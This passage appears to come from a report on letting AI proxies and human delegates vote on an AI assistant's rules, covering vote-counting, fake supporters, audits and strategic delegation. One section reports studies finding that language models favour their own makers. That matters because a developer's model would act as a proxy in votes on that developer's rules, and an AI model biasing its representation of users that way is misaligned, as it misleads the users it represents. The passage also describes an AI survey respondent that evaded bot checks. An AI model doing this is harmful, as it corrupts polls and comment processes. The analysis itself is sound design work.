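If one person wants 8 and the other wants 2, the result is 5, three points from what each wants. The share *r* that each reveals then satisfies 9 = 1 / (1 − *r*), so each reveals 89%. If both want 8, each can rely partly on the other to raise the result, so each reveals only 67% and the result is 7 instead of 8.

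In the general theorem, too, people on opposite sides of the model's assumption reveal more than people on the same side, and nobody reveals everything. Together, the two never get a result closer to their preferences than if they had voted directly. They can still be better off overall if voting directly takes enough effort. In the example where both want 8, the effort must exceed 2.1 for each person, in the same units as the squared distance.

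This proof covers two people, and the problem gets worse with 1,000 users. Under the same effort formula, each user can move the average so little that explaining any of their views isn't worth the effort, so every proxy would vote for 5. Real users may enjoy explaining their views or feel a duty to do so, but a developer should still expect many profiles with little detail, which the model will fill in with its own assumptions.

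### Whether people want one

In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like community decisions to work. About half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who decides for them. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would send one to a meeting in their place. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries but were mostly young and online. The low support for human deciders suggests that ordinary proxy voting may be unpopular too, although the question didn't describe a proxy whom people choose and can dismiss.

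The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes an earlier round in which about eight in ten people preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings. A developer could therefore have the AI draft a ballot for the user to approve. Treating silence as approval would be unwise. Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank proposals for their users, sends a weekly email about an action that may need correcting. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Counting only ballots that users actively approve would be safer, though it would lower turnout.

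### Mistakes that many proxies share

If 1,000 users have 1,000 AI proxies that all run on the same model, the proxies may all make the same mistake. Voting weights show when power is concentrated among a few human delegates, but they don't show this dependence on one model, because each proxy has one vote.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured such mistakes by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Llama model the profiles of real American voters. For the 2020 election, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly and came within about three percentage points of the overall result. But Claude put the Democratic share among men almost 11 points too low. Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial community raised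 Claude's largest error for a racial group from 12 to 26 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy.

The direction of such errors can matter more than their number. Suppose AI proxies replace the organisations in the medication vote and misread 15% of the users at each position. At most 444 votes then go to 8, and the median stays at 5. Now suppose the proxies misread only 87 users, all from the 580 who want 5 or less, and vote 8 for them. They represent 91% of users correctly, but 8 gets 507 votes and wins.

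The voters' profiles in that experiment contained little beyond demographics, ideology and interest in politics, so interviewing each voter might reduce these errors. Habermolt provides some support for this. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive.

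*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect. Users who agree ought to have proxies that agree, so a developer has to compare the proxies with their users, not just with each other.

Using models from several suppliers may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If three models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.78, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The figures for votes could be quite different, because votes express preferences rather than forecasts.

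Users can't solve this on their own, because each has good reason to pick the most accurate model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

### When the developer's model votes on the developer's rules

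A developer that supplies the proxies has a conflict of interest, because its own model would represent users' views on how that model should be trained. The developer might prefer a cautious medication rule to avoid lawsuits, or a permissive one to attract customers.

Some evidence suggests that models favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies. On a scale where 1 means complete partiality, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. At each of these four companies, the newest model was the least partial, though it may have recognised the test. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

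Other results are mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own companies and chief executives. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models judging a post estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 4% lower when the post tagged Google. GPT-5.5 showed no preference for OpenAI. None of these experiments involved a vote on a company's rules, so the danger of biased proxies remains an inference.

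Proxies can be biased without anyone intending it. Suppose the assistant's current default is 2 and the average of users' true views is 5.21. If the proxies give 60% weight to users' views and 40% to the current default, their average vote is 3.93. If the developer adopts that result and the next proxies start from the new default, the following vote is 4.70, and later votes keep getting closer to 5.21. But if the developer ignores the result, or trains the proxies to favour 2 whatever the result, the vote stays at 3.93 however often users are asked.

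Using another company's model would remove the direct conflict, but a competitor may also have an interest in the result. A better check is to have a random sample of users vote for themselves before they see their proxy's vote. If the differences between users' and proxies' votes typically vary by two points, a sample of 200 would show the average difference to within about 0.3 points. The developer could then add that difference to the proxies' average. Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample supplemented with model predictions estimated the whole group's preferences more accurately than the sample alone, which offers some support for combining the two sources. An outside body should draw the sample and calculate the correction so that the developer can't influence either.

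## Checking how many supporters a representative has

Comparing AI proxies with a random sample of users works only if the users are real people, and weighting human proxies by their supporters works only if the supporters are real too. In the medication vote, suppose someone adds 161 false supporters to the patients' association's 420. The association now casts 581 of 1,161 votes. The votes for 5 or less total 580, just under half, so the weighted median moves from 5 to 8 although no real user has changed their mind. The weighted mean rises from 5.21 to 5.60.

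An attacker needs about twice as many false supporters to have the same effect as the 81 real users who switched sides earlier, because each switch also takes a vote from the other side. The number needed depends on the margin between the two sides, so a close vote among a million users can be easier to steal than a lopsided one among a thousand.

The proofs about support-weighting all assume that the supporter count is correct. The weighted median is still the position of the proxy nearest the median supporter, but 161 of the supporters counted are now invented. Pivato and Soh Voutsa's corrected weights can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, 60% of the association's supporters agreed with it, which gave it a weight of 84. If the developer surveys supporters to measure agreement, the false ones can all claim to agree, which raises the association's weight to 84 + 161 = 245. Its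 recorded supporters increase by only 38%, but its weight almost triples, and "yes" now wins the vote on maximum doses by 383 to 280.

### What the developer has to establish

For each supporter that a proxy claims, the developer needs to know that:

- the person exists;
- they are eligible, for example because they use the assistant or live where the rule will apply;
- nobody has already counted them, for this proxy or another one;
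- they agreed to let this proxy vote for them on this kind of question;
- they have not withdrawn since.

Membership of an organisation doesn't establish consent to be represented by it in these votes. Someone may have joined a patients' association for its telephone helpline and not know that it votes on how chatbots behave.

Checks that are too strict can do as much harm as false supporters. If an identity check wrongly rejects 161 of the 580 people who support the other two organisations, 419 remain. The association's 420 votes then outnumber theirs, and the result is again 8.

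### Invented supporters

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that state investigators later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments. One 19-year-old submitted 7.7 million opposing the repeal. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

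The industry campaign had hired six companies to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), these companies instead made up responses and attached the names of real consumers who had not consented. One company copied details stolen in a data breach. Checking that the names and addresses were real would not have caught such comments.

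The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. An honest proxy that paid a firm for each supporter recruited could likewise end up with a false list. The Attorney General recommended that advocacy groups make sure they have people's consent before submitting comments for them, and that government agencies hold the groups and their contractors accountable.

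Schneier on Security (2021) noted that the campaign was discovered because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments on the same scale. Four years later, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that cost about five cents per survey and passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

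A public register of AI agents shows what can go wrong when nobody checks ratings. People and programs rate the agents to help strangers decide which ones to trust. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the register's records on three blockchains. Reviewers do not have to show that they have used an agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The register stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

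A *Sybil attack* uses many false identities to gain extra influence. Xiong and colleagues searched for such attacks by looking for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This flagged 59% of reviewers on one blockchain, 74% on another and 91% on the third. Shared funding doesn't prove that accounts have the same owner, but the largest groups also gave similar scores and labels to one agent after another. On the blockchain with the most ratings, removing the flagged reviewers left 87% of rated agents with no ratings.

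These cases suggest roughly what an attack on the medication vote might cost. The broadband group paid about 49 cents per fake comment, and at that rate 161 false supporters would cost about $80. They would cost $8 at the price of Westwood's survey responses, and between 43 cents and $9 at the price of a rating in the agent register.

### Membership figures and elections

A count can mislead even if every person in it is real. At the British Labour Party's annual conference, each affiliated trade union had votes in proportion to the number of members it paid fees for, and usually cast them as a block. Until the early 1990s, the unions held about nine-tenths of the conference vote. Union leaders chose how many members to affiliate, so the number affiliated could be well above or below the number who supported the party.

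In 2013 the GMB union announced that it would cut the number of members it affiliated to the Labour Party from 420,000 to 50,000. Labour's leader wanted each union member to choose individually whether to affiliate, and GMB expected that few would. The old figure included everyone who had not objected, while the new one was an estimate of how many would actively agree. An AI developer that let organisations count all their members as supporters could overstate their support just as badly.

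France measures union support through elections instead. Until 2008, the law automatically treated five national confederations as representative. Since then, a union has needed at least 10% of the vote in a company's workplace elections to bargain there, and 8% across an industry or the whole country to bargain at that level. Employees vote in secret and don't have to belong to a union, so a union gains nothing by exaggerating its membership. But the official national and industry figures come out only every four years, so a union that loses its supporters in the meantime keeps its status.

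An AI developer can do better than this because its users already have accounts. It can let them choose a proxy in their account settings instead of accepting a list of supporters from the proxy. Consent comes directly from the user, who can withdraw it at any time. The developer still has to make sure that one person doesn't hold several accounts.

### Auditing a list by random sample

Some proxies will represent people who have no account, such as pharmacists who never use the assistant but take calls from people who do. These proxies will have to submit a list of their supporters. Suppose one claims 200,000. An auditor draws 400 names at random and asks each person whether they agreed to let the proxy vote for them. Of those 400 people, 352 (88%) say yes.

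For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) = 0.016.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 85% to 91%. The body therefore probably has between 170,000 and 182,000 real supporters. The size of the list barely affects the width of this interval, so a sample of 400 names would estimate the percentage nearly as precisely for a list of two million.

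The developer could credit the body with the best estimate, 176,000, or with the lower end of the interval, 170,000. Using the best estimate gives the body no reason to clean up its list, since false names neither help nor hurt it on average. Using the lower end does give it a reason, because false names reduce its count. If the body removed its 24,000 false names and all 400 people in a new sample confirmed their support, the lower end would be about 99% of 176,000, or 174,000, which would give the body over 4,000 more votes.

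The drawback is that real supporters lose part of their votes because of false names they didn't add. The rule is also harder on small organisations. If a body could afford to check only 50 names and 44 were confirmed, the confirmation rate would again be 88%, but the lower bound would be 79%. The developer should therefore pay for the audits and use the same sample size for every proxy, unless a list is short enough to check in full.

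In the medication vote, an auditor who checked 100 of the association's 581 claimed supporters would expect about 72 to confirm. The lower bound would be 63%, or 367 votes, and the median would return to 5. The developer can see before any audit that it needs to look closely, because on the reported figures the association leads everyone else by only 581 to 580. With a margin of one vote, checking every supporter would be safer.

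### People who do not answer

Suppose that of the 48 people who did not confirm, 8 said they had never heard of the body and 40 did not reply. The confirmed share is 352 out of 400, or 88%, if the auditor counts the missing replies as a no, and 352 out of 360, or 98%, if the auditor leaves them out. This ten-point difference is larger than the full width of the 95% interval, which covers only random sampling error.

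Counting silence as a no penalises a body whose supporters are ill, busy or wary of strange emails, while leaving out the silent rewards a body whose false supporters have dead addresses. The auditor can do better by choosing 20 of the 40 people who did not reply at random and trying much harder to reach them, by telephone, letter or a visit. If 15 of the 20 confirm, the auditor can assume that about 30 of the 40 would, which brings the estimate to 382 out of 400, or 95.5%.

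More worryingly, the false supporters might reply. An AI system that can complete a survey can also answer an email asking whether it supports the patients' association, so the auditor needs a check that is hard to fake, such as a meeting in person or a call to a phone number from an independent source. Such checks would be far too expensive for 200,000 people but are manageable for 400. The auditor should also choose the sample only after the body has handed over its final list, so that the body can't prepare the people who will be checked.

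Sampling is bad at finding duplicates. Suppose a list of 200,000 entries contains only 100,000 people, each entered twice under slightly different details. In a sample of 400, the chance of drawing both entries for a given person is about (400/200,000)², or four in a million. Across all 100,000 people, the auditor can expect to find 0.4 such pairs and has about a two-in-three chance of finding none. Everyone in the sample would truthfully confirm their support, and the audit would approve a list twice as long as it should be. Finding duplicates requires searching the whole list and comparing it with the other proxies' lists.

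### Making sure each supporter is a different person

Most websites try to prevent duplicate accounts when people register. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual methods and finds weaknesses in all of them.

| Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Puzzle that only humans should be able to solve | AI systems can solve it |
| Email address or phone number | One person can get many |
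| Payment card | Some people have none, and others can create virtual cards |
| Photograph with an identity document | AI can fake it, and it reveals who the person is |

One proposal is a *personhood credential*, a digital certificate that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant, perhaps by looking at a passport or tax number, and gives each person at most one credential. When the holder registers for a vote, their device proves that it has a valid credential not yet used for that vote. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer sees only a pseudonym specific to its own service, which it can't link to the person's activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

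Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can decide who counts as a person or misuse everyone's data. One person could therefore hold a credential from each. They accept this because a limit of a few credentials per person is enough to stop anyone from running thousands of accounts. But a close vote needs a stricter limit. If the developer accepts three issuers, 81 of the association's real supporters could each register twice more and supply 162 extra votes. The developer could accept only one issuer in each country, but it would then depend on that issuer to treat everyone fairly.

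People can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and regular renewal to limit this, but a buyer needs the credential for only a few minutes to cast a vote. Credentials solve the problems of nonexistent supporters and double counting, but the developer still has to find other ways to check that each holder is eligible, agreed to a particular proxy and is voting sincerely.

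Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource*, point out another gap. Checking people only when they join makes it expensive to create false identities but cheap to keep them. They would send every account a fresh challenge in each period, with a short deadline for answering. If one person or one AI session can answer at most *τ* challenges per period, then keeping *s* identities active for *T* periods takes at least

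*sT*/*τ*

periods of work. With monthly challenges and *τ* = 5, keeping 161 false supporters for a year would take about 386 months of work, or 33 people or AI sessions each month.

This approach doesn't require challenges that AI fails. The researchers' earlier design, *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026), assumed that humans would do better than machines. In the later tests, three AI models from 2024 and 2025 solved the challenges 97% to 100% of the time, but each could answer only a few per period.

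The formula guarantees that the cost grows with the number of false supporters, but not that the cost is high. If each session costs one cent per month, an attacker could keep all 161 for a year for about $4. Real supporters would also have to answer every month, and many chose a proxy to avoid this kind of effort. A single demanding check shortly before an important vote would probably exclude fewer of them.

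### Voting rules that tolerate some false supporters

Since no check is perfect, a developer may also want a voting rule that still works when some false supporters get through. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median in the agent register, because an attacker can move a mean any distance with a single extreme rating but needs about half of all ratings to control a median completely. This is good advice where ratings have no limits. In the medication vote, though, false supporters making up only 14% of the total still moved the median by three points. An attacker who is satisfied with moving the median to the next proxy's position needs only enough false supporters to overcome the margin.

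*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) uses the status quo as a safeguard against false voters. Following *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), it treats the status quo as an option that is always on the ballot. A voting rule is *safe* if false voters can't change the status quo against the will of the real ones. It is *live* if the real voters can change the status quo even when all the false voters oppose them.

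*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best way to achieve both is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose that everyone votes on a single proposal and a share *σ* of the votes is false. The developer adds an equal number of imaginary votes against the proposal. If all the false voters support the proposal, the imaginary votes cancel them out, and it passes only if most real voters want it. If all the false voters oppose it, the real voters face 2*σ* opposing votes, half false and half imaginary. They can outvote these only if 1 − *σ* is greater than 2*σ*, so *σ* must be less than one-third, a limit that no other rule can improve on.

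The same method works for the median. Suppose the assistant's current default is 2 and the developer adds 161 imaginary votes there. The total is now 1,322 votes, so the median is the position where the running count first reaches 661. The count is 511 at position 2 and 741 at position 5, so the median returns to 5. If the current default were 8, however, the imaginary votes would be added at 8, and the median would be 8, as the false supporters want. The rule therefore stops false supporters from changing the model's current behaviour but not from preserving it.

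This protection can block a real majority. If the developer allows for 13.9% false votes and there are none, the rule adds 139 imaginary votes for the status quo to the votes of 1,000 real users. A proposal then needs 570 votes to pass instead of 501. A developer that likes its current default could also exaggerate the likely share of false votes to make change harder, so an independent auditor should estimate that share.

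People who don't vote make the problem harder, because the false voters then face less opposition. If *μ* is the share of real people who abstain, out of all real and false voters together, Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if

3*σ* + 2*μ* < 1.

With 10% false voters, fewer than 35% may abstain. If abstainers have the same views as voters, the limit rises to 70%. On a yes-or-no question, people count as having voted if their proxies vote the way they would have, so the original limit of one-third applies again.

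When a ballot has three or more unordered options and the one with the most votes wins, adding imaginary votes fails because false voters can help one new option overtake another that more real people prefer. Meir and colleagues instead keep the status quo unless a new option wins a large enough majority of all votes.

### Secret delegations and public totals

The easiest way to let everyone check a count is to publish the names of each proxy's supporters. People listed without their agreement could then find their names and object. But the list would also show who supports an HIV charity, or which nurses back an organisation their employer dislikes. Anyone buying votes could use it to check that the people they paid had given their support.

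Even a list without medical secrets can put pressure on people. In DAOs, online groups that vote with digital tokens, delegations are usually public. Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues (2025), in *Kite*, say that members are reluctant to leave a delegate who will see them go. In Nouns DAO, delegates cast an average of 70% of votes between August 2021 and September 2025.

Kite keeps delegations secret, even from the delegates. If it were adapted to the medication vote, each user would submit three encrypted numbers, one for each organisation. A supporter of the patients' association would encrypt 1, 0 and 0, and a supporter of the nurses' body would encrypt 0, 1 and 0. Anyone can add up the encrypted numbers without being able to read them, so the system could calculate encrypted totals of 420, 230 and 350. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each submission is valid. Without it, one user could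 encrypt 162 instead of 1, which would have the same effect as adding 161 false supporters.

If the first two organisations then vote yes on a clause and the safety group votes no, the system adds up the encrypted totals on each side, and a committee decrypts only the two sums, 650 and 350. Proxies can vote publicly, so supporters can still hold them to account. Submitting a delegation took between 7 and 167 seconds on an ordinary computer, and more privacy took longer.

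The committee's members need to be chosen carefully, because enough of them acting together could decrypt individual delegations. The developer might want to know which users support its critics, so it shouldn't control the committee. One solution is to give each proxy and a few outside bodies a share of the key, and to require most of them to cooperate to decrypt anything.

Kite counts tokens, not people, so an AI developer would have to combine it with personhood credentials or another check on who may register. Without such a check, Kite would count the votes of fake supporters along with those of real ones. A correct count also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model to follow the result.

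Secrecy makes it harder to see when one proxy has become too powerful, because nobody knows the totals before the vote. Publishing exact totals would solve this but could reveal whom individuals chose. Kite hides whom a person delegates to, but not that they have changed their delegation. If Ana is the only person to change hers one day, and the nurses' body falls from 230 supporters to 229 while the safety group rises by one, everyone can work out that she switched from the nurses to the safety group.

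Nazirkhanova and colleagues suggest adding enough random noise to the published totals to hide any one person's choice. If the noise is typically about ten votes, the nurses' body might appear to have 223 supporters one week and 238 the next. Users could still see that no organisation was close to a majority, but not whether the association led by 581 to 580, so the final count would have to use the exact figures. In the medication vote, each organisation holds a different position, so publishing the votes for each position would reveal the three totals anyway. Doing this once, after the vote, does little harm, but repeated exact results could expose people who switch organisations between votes.

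Kite does not prevent people from selling their votes. A supporter can keep the information used to encrypt their delegation and later show a buyer what they chose. In some voting systems, people can protect themselves by secretly changing their vote after the buyer has gone. Kite makes every change visible, so a buyer who sees one can refuse to pay. Preventing vote selling would take a system in which voters cannot prove their choice to anyone else, even if they want to. Protection from social pressure may be enough for most questions about a chatbot's behaviour, but it would not be enough if a drug company had millions at stake in the medication rule.

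## Strategic delegation and misreported preferences

Even if the developer has confirmed that all 1,000 supporters in the medication vote are real, proxies and supporters may gain by voting for a position other than the one they most want. Suppose the position with the most votes wins. If every group votes for the position it most wants, the patients' association wins with 420 votes for 8. The safety group wants 2 but prefers 5 to 8, so it can join the nurses' body in voting for 5, which then wins by 580 votes to 420.

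### The median's protection against misreporting

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote against one's favourite can only help the other option. A developer who puts three unrelated draft clauses on one ballot therefore cannot rule out that someone will sometimes gain by misreporting, though the theorem does not establish how often.

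The theorem no longer applies if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each voter has a favourite position on a scale and likes other positions less the further they are from it in either direction. The median is then strategyproof. The patients' association would like a result above 5, but any vote above 5 leaves the median where it is. If the association voted for 4, the median would fall to 4, which it likes even less.

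The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median stays strategyproof if the organiser adds fixed imaginary votes. The imaginary votes for the status quo that protect against false supporters count as fixed if the developer sets their number and position in advance. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) builds on Moulin's result and also covers voters with different weights.

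Adding imaginary votes can also make the median more of a compromise. Suppose 600 users want 10 and 400 want 0, so the ordinary median is 10. The developer adds 1,000 imaginary votes, spread evenly from 0 to 10. The 400 real votes at 0 and 600 of the imaginary votes now lie at or below 6. That is half of the 2,000 votes, so the new median is 6. The mean of the real votes is also 6, but users could move the mean in their favour by exaggerating, and they can't move this median that way. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategyproof rule that, when users split between the two ends of the scale, sets the result in proportion to the size of each camp.

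Organisations can also gain by exaggerating their votes when the result is a weighted mean. With honest votes, the weighted mean in the medication vote is 5.21. The safety group can lower it to 4.51 by voting for 0 instead of 2. The association can respond by voting for 10, which raises the mean to 5.35, and the nurses' body can then lower it to 5, its favourite, by voting for about 3.5. No organisation can then do better, because the other two have reached the ends of the scale. The mean now equals the median's result, but all three published votes are insincere.

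### Proxies that move to attract supporters

The median protects against misreporting only while the weights stay fixed. In a support-weighted vote, users choose a proxy by its declared position, so a proxy can gain weight by declaring a position it doesn't hold.

If the patients' association still wants 8 but declares 5.8, users choose the nearer of 5 and 5.8, so everyone above 5.4 now backs the association. It keeps its 420 supporters, because they were all closer to 8 than to 5. If at least 81 of the nurses' 230 supporters are also above 5.4, the association has a majority and the result moves from 5 to 5.8.

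This works only if the median user is above 5.4. If the median user is at 4.6, as in an earlier example, the association cannot win over enough people, but the safety group can. If it declares 4.3, it will be closer to the median user than the nurses' body is, and the result will move from 5 to 4.3.

Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, show that when all proxies start from honest positions, one of them can gain by misdeclaring exactly when there are proxies on both sides of the median voter and none at the median. Almost all lists that cover opinion well meet this condition. The proxy nearest the median voter wins, so a proxy on the other side can win instead by declaring a position slightly nearer the median than the winner's.

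The move also brings the result closer to the median voter, and further moves can bring it closer still. Suppose the median user is at 6 and proxies may declare positions in steps of 0.1. The association's best declaration is 6.9, which is slightly closer to 6 than the nurses' 5. The nurses' body responds by declaring 5.2, the association then declares 6.7, and after a total of ten moves the result is exactly 6. Bielous and Meir prove that the result always reaches the median on a scale with fixed steps if every proxy stays on its own side of the median. Without fixed steps, the moves can become so small that the result never settles. In one of their examples, it keeps alternating between about half a point below the median and half a point above it.

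Proxies might also declare positions on the opposite side of the median from their true ones. The result is still at least as close to the median as under honest declarations, provided each proxy returns to its true position whenever doing so improves the result for it and no other move would improve it more. But crossing the median can leave voters worse off overall by increasing their total distance from the result.

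These theorems assume that a declared position is a binding vote. If the association could attract 501 supporters by promising 5.8 and then vote for 8, the result would be 8. The developer should therefore fix the proxies' ballots before users make their final choice. Even then, users can no longer tell from the declarations what the organisations believe, so it is harder to judge how a proxy would handle a clause nobody has drafted yet.

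To know whether a misreport will help, a proxy also needs some idea of where the median user is. Bielous and Meir show that if proxies know only each other's positions, none can find a misreport that might help it and cannot hurt it. If they also know who is currently winning, they can narrow down where the median lies. Their misreports may then make the result worse, but it still converges to the median if each proxy chooses the position that limits its greatest possible regret. A developer that publishes detailed polls of users' positions makes it easier for proxies to work out which misreports would help them.

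### Supporters who choose a more extreme proxy

Bielous and Meir prove that under the weighted median, backing the nearest proxy is always at least as good for a supporter as backing any other, assuming people equally dislike results the same distance above and below their own position. For example, a user at 6 might consider leaving the nurses' body, at 5, for the association, at 8. The switch matters only if it moves the result from 5 to 8, which is further from 6. But a user at 6 who thinks an overcautious assistant is much worse than an overly frank one might prefer 8 to 5 and gain by switching.

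The weighted mean gives supporters a reason to choose a more extreme delegate. Each user who moves from the nurses' body to the association raises the mean by 0.003, so everyone who wants more than 5.21 should switch, and everyone who wants less should move to the safety group. If the nurses' supporters split evenly, 115 each way, the mean stays at 5.21, but the nurses' body has no supporters left. The association then has 535 votes, enough to decide any yes-or-no clause alone, although nobody's views have changed.

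Bargaining can have a similar effect. Suppose two proxies settle halfway between their positions, and one camp's proxy stands at 2. If the other camp wants 6 and sends a proxy at 6, the deal is 4. If it sends a proxy at 10, the deal is 6. The first camp can respond by sending a proxy at 0, which brings the deal to 5, but two proxies that far apart may be unable to agree on anything.

### Delegations that never settle

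Liquid democracy gives people another reason to keep changing their choice, because someone else's decision can change who represents them. *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) gives an example with three voters. Ana wants Ben to represent her but would rather cast her own vote than be represented by Carla. Ben wants Carla to represent him but not Ana, and Carla wants Ana to represent her but not Ben.

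Suppose Ana would most like Ben to represent her, would next prefer to vote herself, and would least like Carla to represent her. Ben's order is Carla, himself, Ana, and Carla's is Ana, herself, Ben. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla now represents Ana, so Ana takes her vote back. Carla then delegates to Ana, which makes Ana Ben's representative, so Ben takes his vote back. When Ana delegates to Ben again, Carla takes her vote back, and the cycle repeats. No arrangement is stable, because at least one of the three always wants to change their choice. Escoffier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-hard. One is certain to exist, whatever people's preferences, only if the network of acquaintances contains no loops.

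In *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences*, Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2018) show that a stable arrangement always exists if people's views lie on a line and everyone prefers closer representatives to more distant ones on the same side. But people who adjust their delegations one at a time may never reach it. They might each delegate to a neighbour slightly to their right, so that a user at 0 ends up with a representative at 10 and has to choose again.

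When it is uncertain who will vote, there may be no stable arrangement of delegations, even if voters' positions lie on a line. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models people who each vote in only some elections and name a delegate for the rest. In this model, a stable arrangement can be impossible with only three voters. One always exists if a vote can be passed on only once, as in ordinary proxy voting, or if it loses weight each time it is passed on, as in Bersetche's model.

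Instability may be rare in practice. Brill and colleagues let simulated voters adjust their delegations in 20,000 random cases, and every case reached a stable arrangement. The voters usually formed cycles on purpose, as people can in LiquidFeedback. In further simulations, total satisfaction under the stable arrangements was at least 97% of an upper limit, compared with about half when nobody delegated.

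A stable arrangement can still be a bad one if voting takes effort. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) models a voter who values being right but subtracts the effort of studying the question. Suppose two people would each be right 80% of the time if they studied it, and each counts that effort as 10 percentage points. Voting is then worth 70 to each. Delegating is worth 80 if the other person votes, but only 50, a coin toss, if both delegate. Each would therefore prefer to delegate while the other votes.

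In a larger group, everyone may rely on the wrong person. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points to each of 20 pharmacists. A volunteer is right 60% of the time with no effort, while each pharmacist would always be right but would lose 45 points to the effort. Voting is then worth 55 points to a pharmacist and delegating to the volunteer is worth 60, so they all delegate to the volunteer. If one pharmacist did the work, the other 19 could delegate to that pharmacist and always be right. A developer could prevent this problem by paying expert proxies for their time.

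Bloembergen and colleagues prove that stable delegation arrangements exist if voting takes no effort or if people know for certain whose interests match their own. They leave the general case open. In simulations with 250 voters who all chose at once, up to half delegated in cycles and lost their votes. When voters took turns, they avoided cycles but all followed one person, who was right about 89% of the time. A direct majority vote among that many people would almost always have been right.

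Support-weighted representation avoids most of these problems. Each user's representative depends only on that user's own choice, because proxies can't pass votes on. Proxies can still neglect to study the question, but users can see whether their proxy voted.

### Bribing the people who hold the votes

If all 1,000 users voted directly for their proxies' current positions, someone who wanted a result of 8 would have to bribe 81 of them. With three proxies, they would only have to bribe the nurses' body, whose 230 votes would bring the total for 8 to 650. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) makes the same point about DAOs, where a briber has to coordinate with many small holders if votes are widely dispersed.

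Voting power is highly concentrated in most DAOs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 DAOs, about four in five of those it examined. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, warns that delegates may be especially attractive targets because a few of them often control many votes.

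Buyers can also automate the trade with a blockchain program that checks how someone voted and releases the payment, as marketplaces such as Votium already do. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) report that anyone can openly buy delegated votes on individual proposals in the DAO Arbitrum. They add that people can also pressure voters without money. Members of the US Electoral College received death threats in 2016, and two resigned instead of voting.

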